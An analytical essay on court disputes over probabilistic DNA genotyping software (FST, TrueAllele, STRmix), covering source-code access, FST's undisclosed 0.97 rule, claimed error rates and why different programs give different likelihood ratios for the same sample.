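On June 7, 2016, a federal judge in New York ordered production of FST's source code in *United States v. Johnson*, according to *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026). Nathaniel Adams, an expert for the defense, read the code and found the 0.97 rule. The judge later lifted the order keeping the code confidential, and the news organization ProPublica obtained the code and published it online, according to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny*.

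Computer scientist Jeanna Matthews and her coauthors then ran FST with and without the rule. Her coauthors included Adams and Clinton Hughes, a defense lawyer who had litigated against FST. The rule affected 104 of 439 samples (23.7%), and the team concluded that it skewed results toward including people who had not contributed DNA. But in 28,000 comparisons with non-contributors, both versions of FST produced 23 false positives, though the rule changed which people FST wrongly implicated. A study that only counted errors would have found no difference.

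Craig O'Connor, an assistant director at the laboratory, replied that the rule could slightly raise or lower a ratio, depending on the case. He pointed out that the great majority of non-contributors still had ratios well below 1. John Buckleton and James Curran, who testified for the prosecution in *Burrus*, helped rebuild FST to study the rule and concluded that it did not always hurt defendants. Buckleton was a developer of the competing program STRmix, and both groups of researchers had an interest in the outcome.

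Buckleton and Curran also denied that anyone had hidden the rule, saying that comments in the code explained it clearly. Mitchell told Buckleton that a description of the rule was cut from the published paper during editing. That explanation is plausible, but the comments did not help defendants because the code was unreleased. In 2017 defense organizations complained to the state that the laboratory had changed FST without fully validating the change or presenting it to the subcommittee. The subcommittee found no merit in the complaint but did not decide whether the rule was a material change.

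The rule could overstate the likelihood of guilt in an individual case, and critics have often said that it did, but the evidence that it did so overall is weak. There is much stronger evidence that the laboratory failed to disclose the rule.

FST's replacement is also weaker evidence of a flaw than it may seem. The laboratory began using STRmix for new cases in 2017. O'Connor explained that the national DNA database had started to require more loci, so the laboratory needed a new testing kit, and that buying STRmix was easier than validating FST again. The laboratory kept FST for comparisons involving samples it had tested with the old kit.

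### Williams and the hearing that followed

In *People v Cadman Williams* (2020), New York's highest court ruled that a trial judge had abused his discretion by admitting FST results without a Frye hearing. The state commission's approval alone was not enough to show general acceptance. The court wanted support from scientists "with no professional interest in its acceptance", a phrase the New Jersey Appellate Division later quoted.

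Chun admitted FST in 2023 after hearing eight witnesses in a murder case from 1980. He found that prosecution experts had answered the criticisms persuasively and that the 0.97 rule was a matter for cross-examination. Buckleton had also checked that the rule was not triggered in that case. A New Jersey appeals court had already rejected FST in *State v. Rochat*, partly because only the laboratory that created it had used it. Chun disagreed, citing conference presentations and published papers about the program.

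### Access to TrueAllele's code in State v. Pickett

In April 2017 two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They chased and arrested Corey Pickett and Jonathan Ferrara. The state laboratory could not interpret the DNA from the guns by traditional methods, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh company. Using its program TrueAllele, the company linked Pickett to DNA on a revolver and a ski mask but did not link Ferrara to any of the samples.

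No New Jersey court had yet assessed TrueAllele, and prosecutors asked for a Frye hearing. Mark Perlin, a cofounder of Cybergenetics, testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, Pickett's lawyers asked for TrueAllele's source code. Perlin said that the 170,000 lines were a trade secret and that a person reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to finish. The company offered a supervised inspection that allowed only handwritten notes and carried an automatic $1 million penalty for any breach of confidentiality. The trial judge sided with the prosecution.

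The New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that decision on February 3, 2021. It held that a defendant must show a particular need for the code of a novel DNA program to get it, and that Pickett had done so. The judge should consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, whether a protective order can keep the code confidential, and anything unusual about the case.

The New Jersey judges relied heavily on FST's history in finding a rational basis for access to TrueAllele's code. The laboratory had validated FST and experts had approved it, yet a defense expert found an undisclosed step by reading the code. The judges reasoned that nobody outside the company had checked TrueAllele for similar problems, without assuming that it had any. They overstated the case against FST, writing that the review had shown it to be unreliable and that New York had to eliminate it. But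 their argument for access requires only that a published method can differ from the program meant to carry it out.

Cen and colleagues recount that a California appeals court refused access to TrueAllele's code in *Chubbs* (2015), partly because patents and articles already described the method. FST shows why that reasoning is weak, since its published description did not mention the 0.97 rule. Most courts have still refused requests for source code, and Judge Bove's court admitted TrueAllele without it in *Anderson*.

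Prosecutors in *Pickett* relied on 36 validation studies, only seven of which had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Perlin was an author of six and had given professional guidance on the seventh. The judges distrusted these studies partly because Perlin had a financial interest in TrueAllele's success and programmers tend to overlook their own mistakes. The studies also did not examine whether the source code correctly implemented the method. Developers have to test their own products, and their involvement doesn't make a study wrong, but it is a good reason for someone else to repeat the work.

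The judges were equally skeptical of the many earlier rulings that had admitted TrueAllele. In 2012, a Pennsylvania court relied on two studies that Perlin had written or cowritten, but did not mention his role. Later courts cited that ruling, much as judges had cited earlier rulings on fingerprints, and the New Jersey judges called the result a "house of cards".

The Appellate Division sent the case back with instructions to release the code under a protective order and then finish the Frye hearing. It left the details to the trial judge but criticized the automatic penalty and the restriction to handwritten notes. The next month, The Markup reported that Pickett's lawyers and lawyers in a federal case in Pittsburgh had won access to an electronic copy of the code that their experts could run and test. There appears to be no published decision on the findings of the code review in Pickett's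 case or on whether the judge then admitted the TrueAllele results.

### Errors in the theory, the program and its use

A DNA result can be wrong because the theory is unsound, because the program doesn't implement the theory correctly, or because someone misused a sound program in a particular case. With FST, choosing a drop-out rate from the amount of DNA was a question of theory. The deleted words were a fault in the program. The 0.97 rule was deliberate, but with it the program no longer matched its published description.

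A validation study can catch errors in both the theory and the program, since either may produce wrong answers on known samples. It can't always show which one caused the error, and it may miss a fault that affects only unusual samples. It also doesn't cover changes made to the program later. Upturn, a nonprofit that filed a brief supporting Pickett, pointed out that the version of TrueAllele used in his case was newer than every validation study the prosecution had cited.

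Buckleton told Chun that testing finds more errors than reading code. His company had disclosed 14 coding errors in STRmix, all found by testing. That is good evidence for thorough testing, but it doesn't make code review unnecessary. Matthews and her coauthors could test what the 0.97 rule did only after Adams found it by reading the code.

The New Jersey judges argued that validation is especially limited here because a likelihood ratio has no true value to compare it with. A breath test, by contrast, can be checked against a blood sample. The judges are right about any single ratio, but researchers can test many ratios together. If a program's ratios are sound, no more than one in 1,000 random non-contributors should get a ratio of 1,000 or higher. However, checking a claimed ratio of several hundred million this way would take hundreds of millions of comparisons.

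A general validation study can't reveal misuse in a particular case. In *Burrus*, the laboratory ran FST on the assumption that a sample from under the victim's fingernail contained DNA from two people, and FST produced a ratio of 476 million. Dan Krane, a defense expert, noted that one locus had six alleles, which suggested at least three people. The sample also contained only 19 picograms of DNA, while the laboratory had measured drop-out in mixtures only down to 25 picograms. Buckleton reanalyzed the data with a different program and got ratios of 3.2 billion for two contributors and 2.2 billion for three. The number of contributors therefore made little difference to his result, but he had to redo the calculation on that sample to find out.

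## United States v. Anderson, which admitted TrueAllele without its source code

On March 26, 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for an area that includes Pennsylvania and New Jersey, held that prosecutors could use a TrueAllele result against Hunter Anderson even though his lawyers had never received the program's source code. The judges thought it was enough that the defense could run and test the program. Five years earlier, in *Pickett*, a New Jersey state court had ordered TrueAllele's developer, Cybergenetics, to release the code.

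### The gun and the ratio

In October 2019, Pennsylvania police found a .40 caliber pistol in a bag that also held Anderson's ID. Federal law bars people with felony convictions from having guns, so the case depended on whether he had possessed it. The state police laboratory swabbed the gun and found DNA from several people, but could not determine whether any of it was Anderson's. The police sent the data to Cybergenetics. The sample was a four-person mixture, according to Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele® Featured On Dateline Episode in Bucket Hat Case* (2024). TrueAllele calculated that the mixture was 11.5 trillion times more probable if Anderson had contributed to it than if another Caucasian person had.

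In *United States v. Anderson*, the defendant asked the trial court to exclude the result. Chief Judge Brann (2023) heard Mark Perlin for the prosecution and Nathaniel Adams and Jeanna Matthews for the defense. Adams had found the 0.97 rule in FST's code, and Matthews had tested its effects. Brann admitted the evidence. Anderson then pleaded guilty while keeping the right to appeal, so no jury heard the figure of 11.5 trillion.

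The Third Circuit could overturn Brann's ruling only for abuse of discretion. Judge Bove wrote for the court that TrueAllele was "reliable enough" and that cross-examination was the place to raise any flaws.

### What the defense received instead of the code

The first Daubert factor is whether a method can be tested. Bove found that TrueAllele could be tested and that the defense had the means to test it. Prosecutors had offered Anderson's lawyers a computer running TrueAllele, the DNA profiles from the case and about 27,000 other profiles from a university laboratory. The lawyers also had the algorithm, records of the company's own testing, and a log of code changes, including bug fixes. Cybergenetics had run the case profiles through five programs from other developers, which gave similar ratios.

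Cybergenetics reports that the defense refused to test the software. The company has an interest in saying so, but Bove doesn't describe any defense test either. The lack of a test weakened Anderson's argument for access to the source code, because he hadn't used the way of checking the program that he already had.

Bove called the source code "just a compilation of words and programmer syntax" that carried out an algorithm the defense already had. This assumes that the code does what the algorithm describes, but FST's code did not. The change log helps only partly, because it can show faults that Cybergenetics noticed and fixed but not those that nobody has noticed.

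A better reason to doubt that the code would have helped Anderson is that one of his experts had already read it, under a protective order in *United States v. Ellis*, the federal case in Pittsburgh. At Anderson's hearing the expert did not identify any specific fault from that review, and Anderson's lawyers never asked for relief from the order so that he could. The expert had wanted more access in *Ellis* than he received, so his failure to name a fault doesn't prove that the code is sound. The defense instead cited an industry average of six errors per thousand lines of code. For a program of 170,000 lines, the length Perlin gave in *Pickett*, this would mean about 1,000 errors, but the average doesn't show how many, if any, could change a likelihood ratio.

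Bove also wrote that "Daubert is not a criminal discovery device". He pointed to other rules that require prosecutors to disclose evidence, including the constitutional duty to hand over anything favorable to the defense. Those rules cover information that the prosecution team possesses, so they may not cover code that a private company keeps to itself.

### Peer review, standards and the choice of field

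The government produced 42 validation studies of TrueAllele. Eight had passed peer review, and Perlin had co-written seven of those. Bove considered Perlin's authorship a matter for cross-examination, because the journals' anonymous reviewers were independent of Perlin. Matthews had told Brann that peer reviewers don't receive the software and aren't asked whether it is reliable enough for a criminal trial. Brann accepted that this might be true but said peer review was only one of several factors.

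Virginia's Department of Forensic Science produced the eighth study without Cybergenetics, TrueAllele's developer. In another, a county laboratory in Cleveland and Cybergenetics analyzed the same data on their own computers and got the same match statistics. This shows that TrueAllele gives consistent results when different people run it, though two copies of the program would also share any fault in the code.

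On standards, Bove relied on guidelines from an FBI-sponsored working group (2015) and a national standard for validating this kind of software (2020). The main evidence that TrueAllele met them was a set of documents in which Cybergenetics explained how it complied with each provision. The defense disputed some of those explanations. For example, it argued that under the national standard a laboratory is expected to calibrate the software on its own past data, while Perlin had testified that TrueAllele needs no calibration because it derives its settings from the evidence in each case. Brann found that the wording the defense relied on came from a supporting note, which was written on the assumption that such programs are calibrated but does not require it.

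Anderson's experts also wanted TrueAllele to meet the software standards of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. They said that computer scientists and software engineers did not accept the program as reliable. Bove answered that the relevant field was instead forensic DNA identification, which an earlier case had described as the community of "forensic geneticists". In that field, about 400 organizations and more than 250 criminal defense teams had used TrueAllele.

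Bove worried that the defense argument had no natural limit, since nearly all scientists use software and a court could end up polling engineers about every instrument. That concern is fair for routine tools, but forensic geneticists, who are the right people to ask whether the statistical theory is sound, have no special ability to judge whether 170,000 lines of code implement it correctly. A court could put each question to the people who can answer it. By choosing a single field, Bove left the question about the code mostly to the validation studies.

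### The claimed error rate of one in 146 trillion

Bove listed two false-positive rates for TrueAllele. One, 0.005%, came from a 2014 study of evidence from 72 criminal cases, which Perlin wrote with the Virginia laboratory. According to Brann, the researchers compared 10,000 random reference profiles with each of 100 genotypes that TrueAllele had matched. That made a million comparisons with people who were almost certainly not contributors, so a rate of 0.005% would mean about 50 false positives. Perlin testified that human analysts wrongly include people 2% to 6% of the time.

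The other rate was one in 146 trillion, Perlin's figure for the chance that someone whose DNA was not on the gun would get a ratio as high as Anderson's. No study could have measured this directly, because by the 3/n rule it would take more than 400 trillion error-free comparisons to support it. Perlin instead had TrueAllele calculate ratios for all possible genotypes and work out how rarely one would reach 11.5 trillion.

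Brann concluded that this figure was not an error rate for the method. He agreed with Anderson that it described one result and came from "the same math and operation of the same program" that Anderson was challenging. He relied on the Virginia study instead. Bove repeated the figure in his discussion of error rates without mentioning Brann's objection.

### Why high ratios are rare among non-contributors

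Perlin's figure is less impressive than it sounds because something close to it follows from the definition of a likelihood ratio. Let p(g) be the share of the population with genotype g, and let L(g) be the ratio the program would give a person with that genotype:

L(g) = P(peaks if a person with genotype g contributed) / P(peaks if a random person contributed)

A random person has genotype g with probability p(g), so the denominator is the average of the numerator over the whole population. Dividing values by their average gives numbers that average 1. The ratios of random non-contributors therefore average exactly 1.

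Now suppose that a fraction f of non-contributors get a ratio of at least x. Ratios can't be negative, so this group alone contributes at least f × x to the average. The average is 1, so f × x can't be more than 1, and

f ≤ 1/x

The invented swab with alleles 11, 12 and 15 shows this at a single locus. With no drop-out, 11% of strangers fit the evidence, and each gets a ratio of 1/0.11, or about 9. The other 89% get zero, so the average is 0.11 × (1/0.11) = 1. The share of strangers who fit, 0.11, is exactly one over their ratio.

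For Anderson's result, the bound is one in 11.5 trillion. Perlin's figure is about 13 times smaller, which is consistent with the bound. That figure adds very little to the ratio, and it can't serve as a check on the ratio because both assume that the model correctly describes how DNA behaves, that the code correctly carries out the model, and that the data come from the right samples.

The bound also depends on the assumption that the non-contributor is a random, unrelated person. At each locus, full brothers have a one in four chance of inheriting the same pair of alleles from their parents. Over the 20 loci that the national DNA database now requires, the chance that a brother shares all of them is at least (1/4)^20, or about one in 1.1 trillion, which is more than 100 times Perlin's figure. Neither opinion suggests that a brother of Anderson's touched the gun.

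The bound is a more useful test of the program at lower ratios. Among a million non-contributors, it allows up to 10,000 ratios of 100 or higher. Perlin testified that the Virginia study's error rate for ratios between 100 and 10,000 was one in a million. This is good evidence that TrueAllele does not produce moderately high ratios too often, but it doesn't cover ratios anywhere near the trillions.

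### How a rare mistake outweighs a coincidence

An innocent person can get a high ratio through error as well as coincidence. Someone in the laboratory might swap two tubes or contaminate the evidence with the suspect's reference sample, or a coding error might inflate the result. Let e be the chance that a mistake of this kind gives a non-contributor a ratio of 11.5 trillion or more. The total chance of a false result is at most about e + 1/11.5 trillion. The second term hardly matters unless e is itself below one in several trillion.

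If a true contributor would always get such a result, the evidence can't justify a likelihood ratio much above 1/e, even if the program reports a higher one. The table shows the effect for a suspect whose odds of having left the DNA are 1 to 1,000 based on the other evidence.

| Chance of a mistake that produces the result | What the result is really worth | Probability that the suspect left the DNA |
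|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 trillion | All but 1 in 11.5 billion |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1,000,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 100,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 10,000 | 91% |

The last three rows would not change if the program had reported a ratio a thousand times higher. The mistake rates are invented, and neither Brann nor Bove cited a measured one. Anderson's starting odds were much worse for him than 1 to 1,000, because the gun was in a bag with his ID. The DNA could be strong evidence against him even if the reported ratio, in the trillions, were meaningless.

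Anderson argued that Perlin's rates left out mistakes by operators and faults in the code. Bove called this "little more than defense speculation". He noted that the defense could have tested for both kinds of error, and that it had not challenged the state laboratory's handling of the samples. Those are fair criticisms of how Anderson argued his case. But one in 146 trillion is still not the chance that the result was wrong, and a juror who heard it described as an error rate would probably think it was.

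### Gissantaner, Russell and the limits of validation

Bove relied heavily on *United States v. Gissantaner* (Sutton, 2021), in which another federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, reversed a trial judge who had excluded a STRmix result. Police had found a pistol in a chest belonging to Daniel Gissantaner's roommate. STRmix attributed 7% of the DNA on the pistol, about eight or nine cells' worth, to a third contributor. It calculated that the DNA evidence was 49 million times more likely if Gissantaner was that contributor than if he was not.

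The trial judge wanted studies by people unconnected to STRmix's developers. Sutton held that Daubert does not require such studies, and at least two of the more than 50 peer-reviewed articles on STRmix were independent anyway. One study compared DNA mixtures with 300,000 people known not to have contributed to them, and STRmix wrongly included about 1%, mostly with low likelihood ratios. The Michigan laboratory that ran STRmix had also tested it on samples as difficult as Gissantaner's, including one in which the smallest contributor supplied only 4% of the DNA.

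Sutton added that it was "puzzling" to distrust STRmix on a 7% contributor when the 7% figure came only from STRmix. This argument is weak because a tool can show that something is too small for it to measure accurately, as a kitchen scale can with a pinch of saffron. The laboratory's own tests on small contributors are a much better answer to the objection.

*Gissantaner* also offers little support for withholding source code. Gissantaner's lawyers did not complain on appeal about the access they had to STRmix's code, so Sutton had no reason to decide what should happen when a company refuses to give access.

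PCAST had been more cautious about such mixtures. In 2016 it found that published studies supported some of these programs for mixtures of up to three people, if the smaller contributor in question supplied at least 20% of the DNA. Gissantaner's 7% and Anderson's four-person mixture both fell outside that range. PCAST expected the range to grow as researchers published more tests, and it did. Sutton cited data from 31 laboratories on small contributors, and Bove cited a peer-reviewed TrueAllele study with up to ten contributors. An overall error rate does not show whether anyone has tested the program on samples like the one in the case. PCAST's limits address that question, but neither judge discussed them.

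In *United States v. Jazzmon Russell* (2024), another gun case, the Ninth Circuit vacated a conviction and told the trial court to decide whether the STRmix evidence was reliable. The trial judge had admitted it without explanation, saying only that the expert "qualifies". The samples contained very small amounts of DNA mixed from three or four people. The laboratory appeared to have validated STRmix for no more than three people, and the record did not show what percentage of the DNA was supposed to be Russell's. The Ninth Circuit distinguished *Gissantaner* because the Michigan laboratory in that case had validated STRmix for small amounts of DNA and for people who contributed only a small share of it. The court also cited two California trial judges who had excluded DNA results because the laboratory had not validated its software for enough contributors.

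*Russell* is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts, and the court did not find STRmix unreliable. The court's approach is still sound, because a program that works well on three-person mixtures may not work on four-person mixtures, and testing it on those mixtures is the way to find out.

### What NIST kept and what it dropped

The Ninth Circuit had also relied on two statements in a 2021 draft report from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that reviews the science behind forensic methods. According to the draft, there was too little public data for outsiders to assess how reliable DNA mixture interpretation is, and the field lacked "established and accepted criteria" for reliability with complex mixtures containing small amounts of DNA.

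NIST received 63 sets of comments on the draft, running to almost 450 pages (NIST, 2024). The final version, *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), appeared three months after *Russell*. Bove compared the two versions and found that the final one dropped the sentence about accepted criteria but kept the statement about public data. He concluded that *Russell* was unpersuasive, partly for this reason and partly because the trial judge there had held no hearing.

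NIST's removal of the sentence does not mean it had found the opposite to be true, and Bove did not say why NIST removed it. As for the statement that remained, he held that reliability under Daubert has never depended on additional outside review. That may be correct as law, but the statement still shows that NIST, the agency responsible for reviewing these methods, did not think outsiders had enough data to measure their reliability for themselves. The final report by Butler and colleagues discusses the data that independent assessments would need and the testing of programs on samples similar to those in real cases.

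### State v. Caneiro and the missing software review

Defense lawyers made their most direct attack on software in New Jersey, where Paul Caneiro was charged with murdering four people in November 2018. Prosecutors planned to use results from two versions of STRmix. Caneiro's lawyers argued that even if the science behind STRmix were sound, the code that applied it was unreliable. Their computer scientists said that no court should rely on the program before a comprehensive review of the software.

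In *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, the trial judge, Lemieux (2025), heard twelve days of testimony and argument. The witnesses included John Buckleton for the state and Adams for the defense. On March 6, 2025, Lemieux ruled under the *Olenowski* standard that STRmix was reliable in general, as the two laboratories had implemented it, and as they had applied it to this case. He noted that the computer scientists called a full review essential but that none of them had carried one out for the hearing. They had read the supporting documentation, "called it lacking, and gone no further".

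Lemieux acknowledged that the state had to prove STRmix reliable even if the defense did not prove it unreliable, and the Monmouth County Prosecutor's Office (2025) had accepted that burden. His complaint about the experts still has some merit, because a witness who thinks a program may contain serious errors is more convincing after finding one. But the defense argued that someone independent should have verified STRmix before laboratories used it. The state's experts were STRmix's developers, early supporters and regular users. Expecting a defense team to do the missing review shifts much of the work to the side without the burden of proof, and few defendants could pay for it.

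### Refusals in 21 of 24 disputes

Judges have usually refused to order disclosure of TrueAllele's code, declining in 21 of the 24 contested proceedings that Cen and colleagues identified. The researchers did not find that defendants fared better under Daubert, even though it names testing and error rates, while a Frye court can stop once it finds general acceptance. Nebraska's highest court, for example, applied Daubert in *State v. Simmer* and still declined to require independent testing of the code.

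The three exceptions were *Pickett*, decided under Frye; *Ellis*, under Daubert; and *Watson*, a Virginia case under a hybrid standard. All three are fairly recent, and in each the defense cited errors that independent reviewers had found in comparable software. Cen and colleagues suggest that any trend may be over time rather than between legal standards. *Anderson* was decided after *Pickett* and *Ellis* but still admitted TrueAllele without its source code, so the trend is uncertain at best.

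The 21 refusals do not show that TrueAllele's code is sound, because the defense experts in those cases did not get to read it. The refusals are also not independent judgments, since judges cite one another, as Bove cited New York, Nebraska and Pennsylvania rulings on the code. Cybergenetics' own tally, *Appellate Decisions* (2026), counts nine appeals, all upholding TrueAllele's reliability, but it can't include *Pickett*, where the judges reversed a ruling in the company's favor before anyone had decided on reliability.

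### Whether testing can stand in for reading the code

The best argument for Bove's position is that a court needs to know how often the program gives wrong answers, and testing measures this directly. Someone reading the code might find hundreds of untidy lines that never affect a result and still miss the one that does. Courts also accept testing where inspection is impossible. PCAST called for error-rate studies of fingerprint examiners because nobody can directly inspect how an examiner reaches a conclusion, and it would be odd to hold a program that performs better to a stricter standard. Anderson's lawyers could also have tested TrueAllele on DNA mixtures resembling the one on the gun.

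One argument against admitting results without the source code is that testing can miss faults that appear only under particular conditions. If a fault affects one sample in 1,000, a study of 100 samples has about a 90% chance of never encountering it. A tester who doesn't know what triggers the fault can't choose samples that would reveal it, but could find the trigger by reading the code. A study that counts false positives is also poor at detecting exaggeration. If the correct ratio for a true contributor is a million and the program reports a trillion, the study still counts the result as a correct inclusion. The comparison with fingerprint examiners is also weaker than it seems, because people can inspect a program's code but not an examiner's mind.

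Testing matters more than code review for admissibility. Courts should exclude a program that has no relevant validation, even if its code is clean. There is a reasonable case for admitting one that has performed well on samples like the one at issue, but good test results alone don't justify refusing access to the code. Cybergenetics had already shown its code to a defense expert under a protective order in *Ellis*, so another supervised review would probably have been a small burden. Anderson's experts could then have used the computer and the 27,000 profiles to test anything in the code that looked suspicious.

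## Two DNA programs that disagreed about the same sample

In a federal drug case in California, analysts ran two DNA programs, STRmix and TrueAllele, on the same faint traces from a plastic bag. Both results favored the defendant, but TrueAllele's was at least 50,000 times stronger. Comparing programs seems a convenient way to check one whose developer won't release the source code, and in *Anderson* the Third Circuit counted agreement between programs as testing. How much a comparison proves depends on what the programs have in common.

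### A prosecutor's challenge to DNA evidence

The defendant, charged with drug possession, asked for DNA tests on two packages. For one of them, STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 24 in favor of the hypothesis that his DNA was not in the sample. TrueAllele gave a ratio between 1.2 million and 16.7 million for the same hypothesis, depending on the reference population. William Thompson, who had advised the prosecution, described the comparison in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (2023).

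The prosecution asked the judge to exclude DNA evidence because the results helped the defense. Kalafut, Curran, Coble and colleagues (2023), including Buckleton of STRmix, wrote in *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"* that they knew of no earlier case in which prosecutors had tried to suppress results from this kind of software. The judge held a Daubert hearing but never ruled. Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2024) write in their *Commentary on* Thompson's article that the prosecutor dropped the more serious charge because of the DNA evidence, which Perlin has a commercial interest in crediting, and that the court accepted a plea in March 2023.

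The evidence may not have deserved so much attention. Kalafut and colleagues questioned how people had stored and handled the bag, and someone can possess a bag without leaving detectable DNA on its outside.

### How the programs got different answers

Much of the gap came from the data each program used. Analysts measure the height of a DNA peak in relative fluorescence units (rfu). Very low peaks may come from real DNA or from noise, so most laboratories set a threshold and ignore anything below it. The threshold here was 40 rfu, which left STRmix with 24 peaks at 14 loci. TrueAllele models the noise instead of using such a threshold, and it used ten peaks at each of 21 loci, or 210 in all.

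Perlin and colleagues ran STRmix on the sample at ten thresholds from 0 to 90 rfu. The table shows the results they published and the original result.

| Threshold | Peaks used | STRmix ratio in favor of non-contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 90 rfu | 11 | 3.35 |
| 40 rfu (original) | 24 | 24 |
| 20 rfu | 38 | 30.5 million |
| 10 rfu | 54 | 4.8 million |

They concluded that more data yields more information and that the difference in data explains the gap between the two programs' results. That is mostly right, but lowering the threshold from 20 to 10 rfu added 16 peaks and made the result about six times weaker. Some of those peaks may have been noise, or real DNA that happened to fit the defendant.

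Thompson thought other modeling choices mattered too. The programs estimated each person's share of the DNA differently, and TrueAllele assigned ratios at some loci by what he called an ad hoc procedure. Perlin's team replied that the assigned ratios were a minimum value supported by a validation study of missing alleles.

The analyst also had to assume how many people had contributed, and he chose two. Kalafut and colleagues agreed that nothing in the data suggested a third. When they reran STRmix at 25 rfu as an experiment, the ratio in favor of non-contribution was about 125,000 with two contributors and only 20 with three. A calculation that allowed for either number gave about 17,000.

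The figure of 24 was itself one end of a range. STRmix users report the lower bound of the likelihood ratio, which is cautious when the evidence suggests that the defendant contributed DNA to the sample. When the evidence suggests that he did not, the lower bound is the most extreme value in the range, so Thompson objected that reporting it could overstate the case for exclusion. Kalafut and colleagues answered that the software did not show users the upper bound and that they knew of no guidance on which bound to report. They prefer a single best estimate. Elsewhere in their letter they give the ratio as 0.11, or about 9 in favor of non-contribution, which may be that estimate.

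### The dispute over rerunning the analysis

Thompson recommended that analysts rerun STRmix on low-level samples at several thresholds, and sometimes with an extra contributor, and report any large differences. Kalafut and colleagues strongly disagreed. They argued that laboratories choose a threshold when they validate their equipment, and that an analyst who tries others in a particular case may seem to be looking for a better number. The analyst would also have several ratios and no way to tell which was best. They noted that Thompson had once accused DNA analysts of the "Texas sharpshooter fallacy", in which a marksman paints the target around the bullet hole.

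Rerunning the program with different settings can't identify the correct ratio, but it can show how much the answer depends on a setting that jurors would never hear about. If reasonable settings give ratios anywhere from 20 to several million, a single figure makes the evidence look much more precise than it is. A laboratory could avoid shopping for a favorable result by choosing the alternative settings before it sees the suspect's profile and then reporting every result.

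### People v. Hillary

In October 2011, someone strangled a twelve-year-old boy, Garrett Phillips, in his apartment in Potsdam, New York. Prosecutors charged Oral Nicholas Hillary, who had been in a relationship with the boy's mother. Police had collected dozens of DNA samples. The state police laboratory excluded Hillary as a source of every sample it could compare with his profile, but it could neither include nor exclude him as a source of the DNA from under the boy's fingernails.

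The laboratory then turned to Cybergenetics. The trial judge's ruling, *Decision and Order DNA Analysis Admissibility* (Catena, 2016), describes TrueAllele's results as inconclusive. In a 2014 email that Kalafut and colleagues quote, Perlin wrote that the loci at best cancelled each other out and that the total usually counted against a match. The company went further in *New York judge again precludes STRmix from Hillary trial* (2016), announcing that TrueAllele had shown Hillary was "not connected to the DNA evidence".

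Prosecutors next sent the data to the institute in New Zealand where Buckleton worked, and STRmix gave a ratio of about 300,000 in favor of Hillary having contributed. This time only STRmix linked the suspect to the sample, whereas in the drug case the two programs had differed only about the strength of an exclusion. Kalafut and colleagues thought TrueAllele's much lower threshold was again a plausible reason for the difference. The sample was difficult, with about 100 times as much of the boy's DNA as of the other person's, according to STRmix's *The People of the State of New York versus Oral Nicholas Hillary*.

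Catena excluded the STRmix result because the state police laboratory had never validated the program internally, not because the programs disagreed. In an internal validation, a laboratory tests a program on samples it has processed itself. Catena found that STRmix passed the Frye test, since forensic scientists generally accepted it. But New York law also required prosecutors to show that the analysts had used the technique properly in this case, and without an internal validation they failed to do so.

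STRmix needs six settings that describe how a particular laboratory's process behaves. Buckleton had to estimate some of them from other sources. He set the drop-in rate to zero, although a higher rate would have helped Hillary, and he relied on "the forgiveness of the system" to absorb small inaccuracies. He testified that validation in the laboratory was the best practice and that he had done the "next best". In *Decision and Order Renew and Reargue DNA*, Catena (2016) refused to reconsider the ruling, and later that month he acquitted Hillary after a trial without a jury.

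The lack of internal validation was a sounder ground for the judge's ruling than the disagreement between the programs would have been. TrueAllele's inconclusive result did not show that STRmix was wrong, but without that validation nobody knew how well STRmix worked on this laboratory's data.

### The "similar" ratios in Anderson

In *Anderson*, Bove wrote that the five other programs Cybergenetics ran on the gun data each gave a ratio "similar" to TrueAllele's 11.5 trillion. Perlin later published the figures in a Forensic Magazine article, *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*.

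| Program | Likelihood ratio | Compared with TrueAllele |
|---|---|---|
| likeLTD 5.5 | 1,710 | 6.7 billion times lower |
| Lab Retriever | 2,300 | 5 billion times lower |
| LRmix | 111 million | 104,000 times lower |
| likeLTD 6.3 | 2.56 trillion | 4.5 times lower |
| EuroForMix | 17.2 trillion | 1.5 times higher |

All five pointed toward Anderson, but only two gave likelihood ratios close to TrueAllele's. The other three were further from TrueAllele's ratio than STRmix's was from TrueAllele's lowest figure in the drug case, where Thompson called the two programs' results strikingly different. Two versions of likeLTD differed by a factor of 1.5 billion.

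Some of the difference has an innocent explanation. LRmix, for example, ignores the heights of the peaks, and a program that uses less information will often give a weaker result. The difference could still matter to a jury. If the other evidence put the odds that a suspect left the DNA at 1 to 1,000, a likelihood ratio of 1,710 would raise the probability to only 63%, while a ratio of 11.5 trillion would make it almost certain.

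The comparison still gave Bove some evidence against a coding error, one of the problems that Anderson's experts had raised. An error that inflated TrueAllele's result into the trillions would be unlikely to have the same effect in EuroForMix or likeLTD 6.3, which other people wrote. But Bove overstated this evidence by calling all five ratios similar.

### How shared errors weaken agreement

Suppose two programs each reach the wrong conclusion in 1% of cases. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 0.01 × 0.01 of cases, or one in 10,000. If their errors are correlated, the chance that both are wrong is

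p² + r × p(1 − p)

where p is each program's error rate and r is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.0001 + 0.00495, or about one in 200. When the first program is wrong, the second now has about a 50% chance of being wrong too. Adding the second program cuts the risk of an undetected error only in half, when an independent one would have cut it by a factor of 100. Even with a correlation of 0.1, both programs are wrong in one case in 917, about 11 times as often as if the errors were independent.

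Neither Bove nor Perlin estimated this correlation for the programs in *Anderson*. For some errors it would be close to 1. If a technician swaps two tubes, every program will analyze the wrong person's DNA. Analysts may also give every program the same wrong number of contributors. Riman, Iyer and Vallone, in *Examining performance and likelihood ratios for two likelihood ratio systems*, treat the software as one part of a larger process of measurement and interpretation, and using a different program does not check the other parts.

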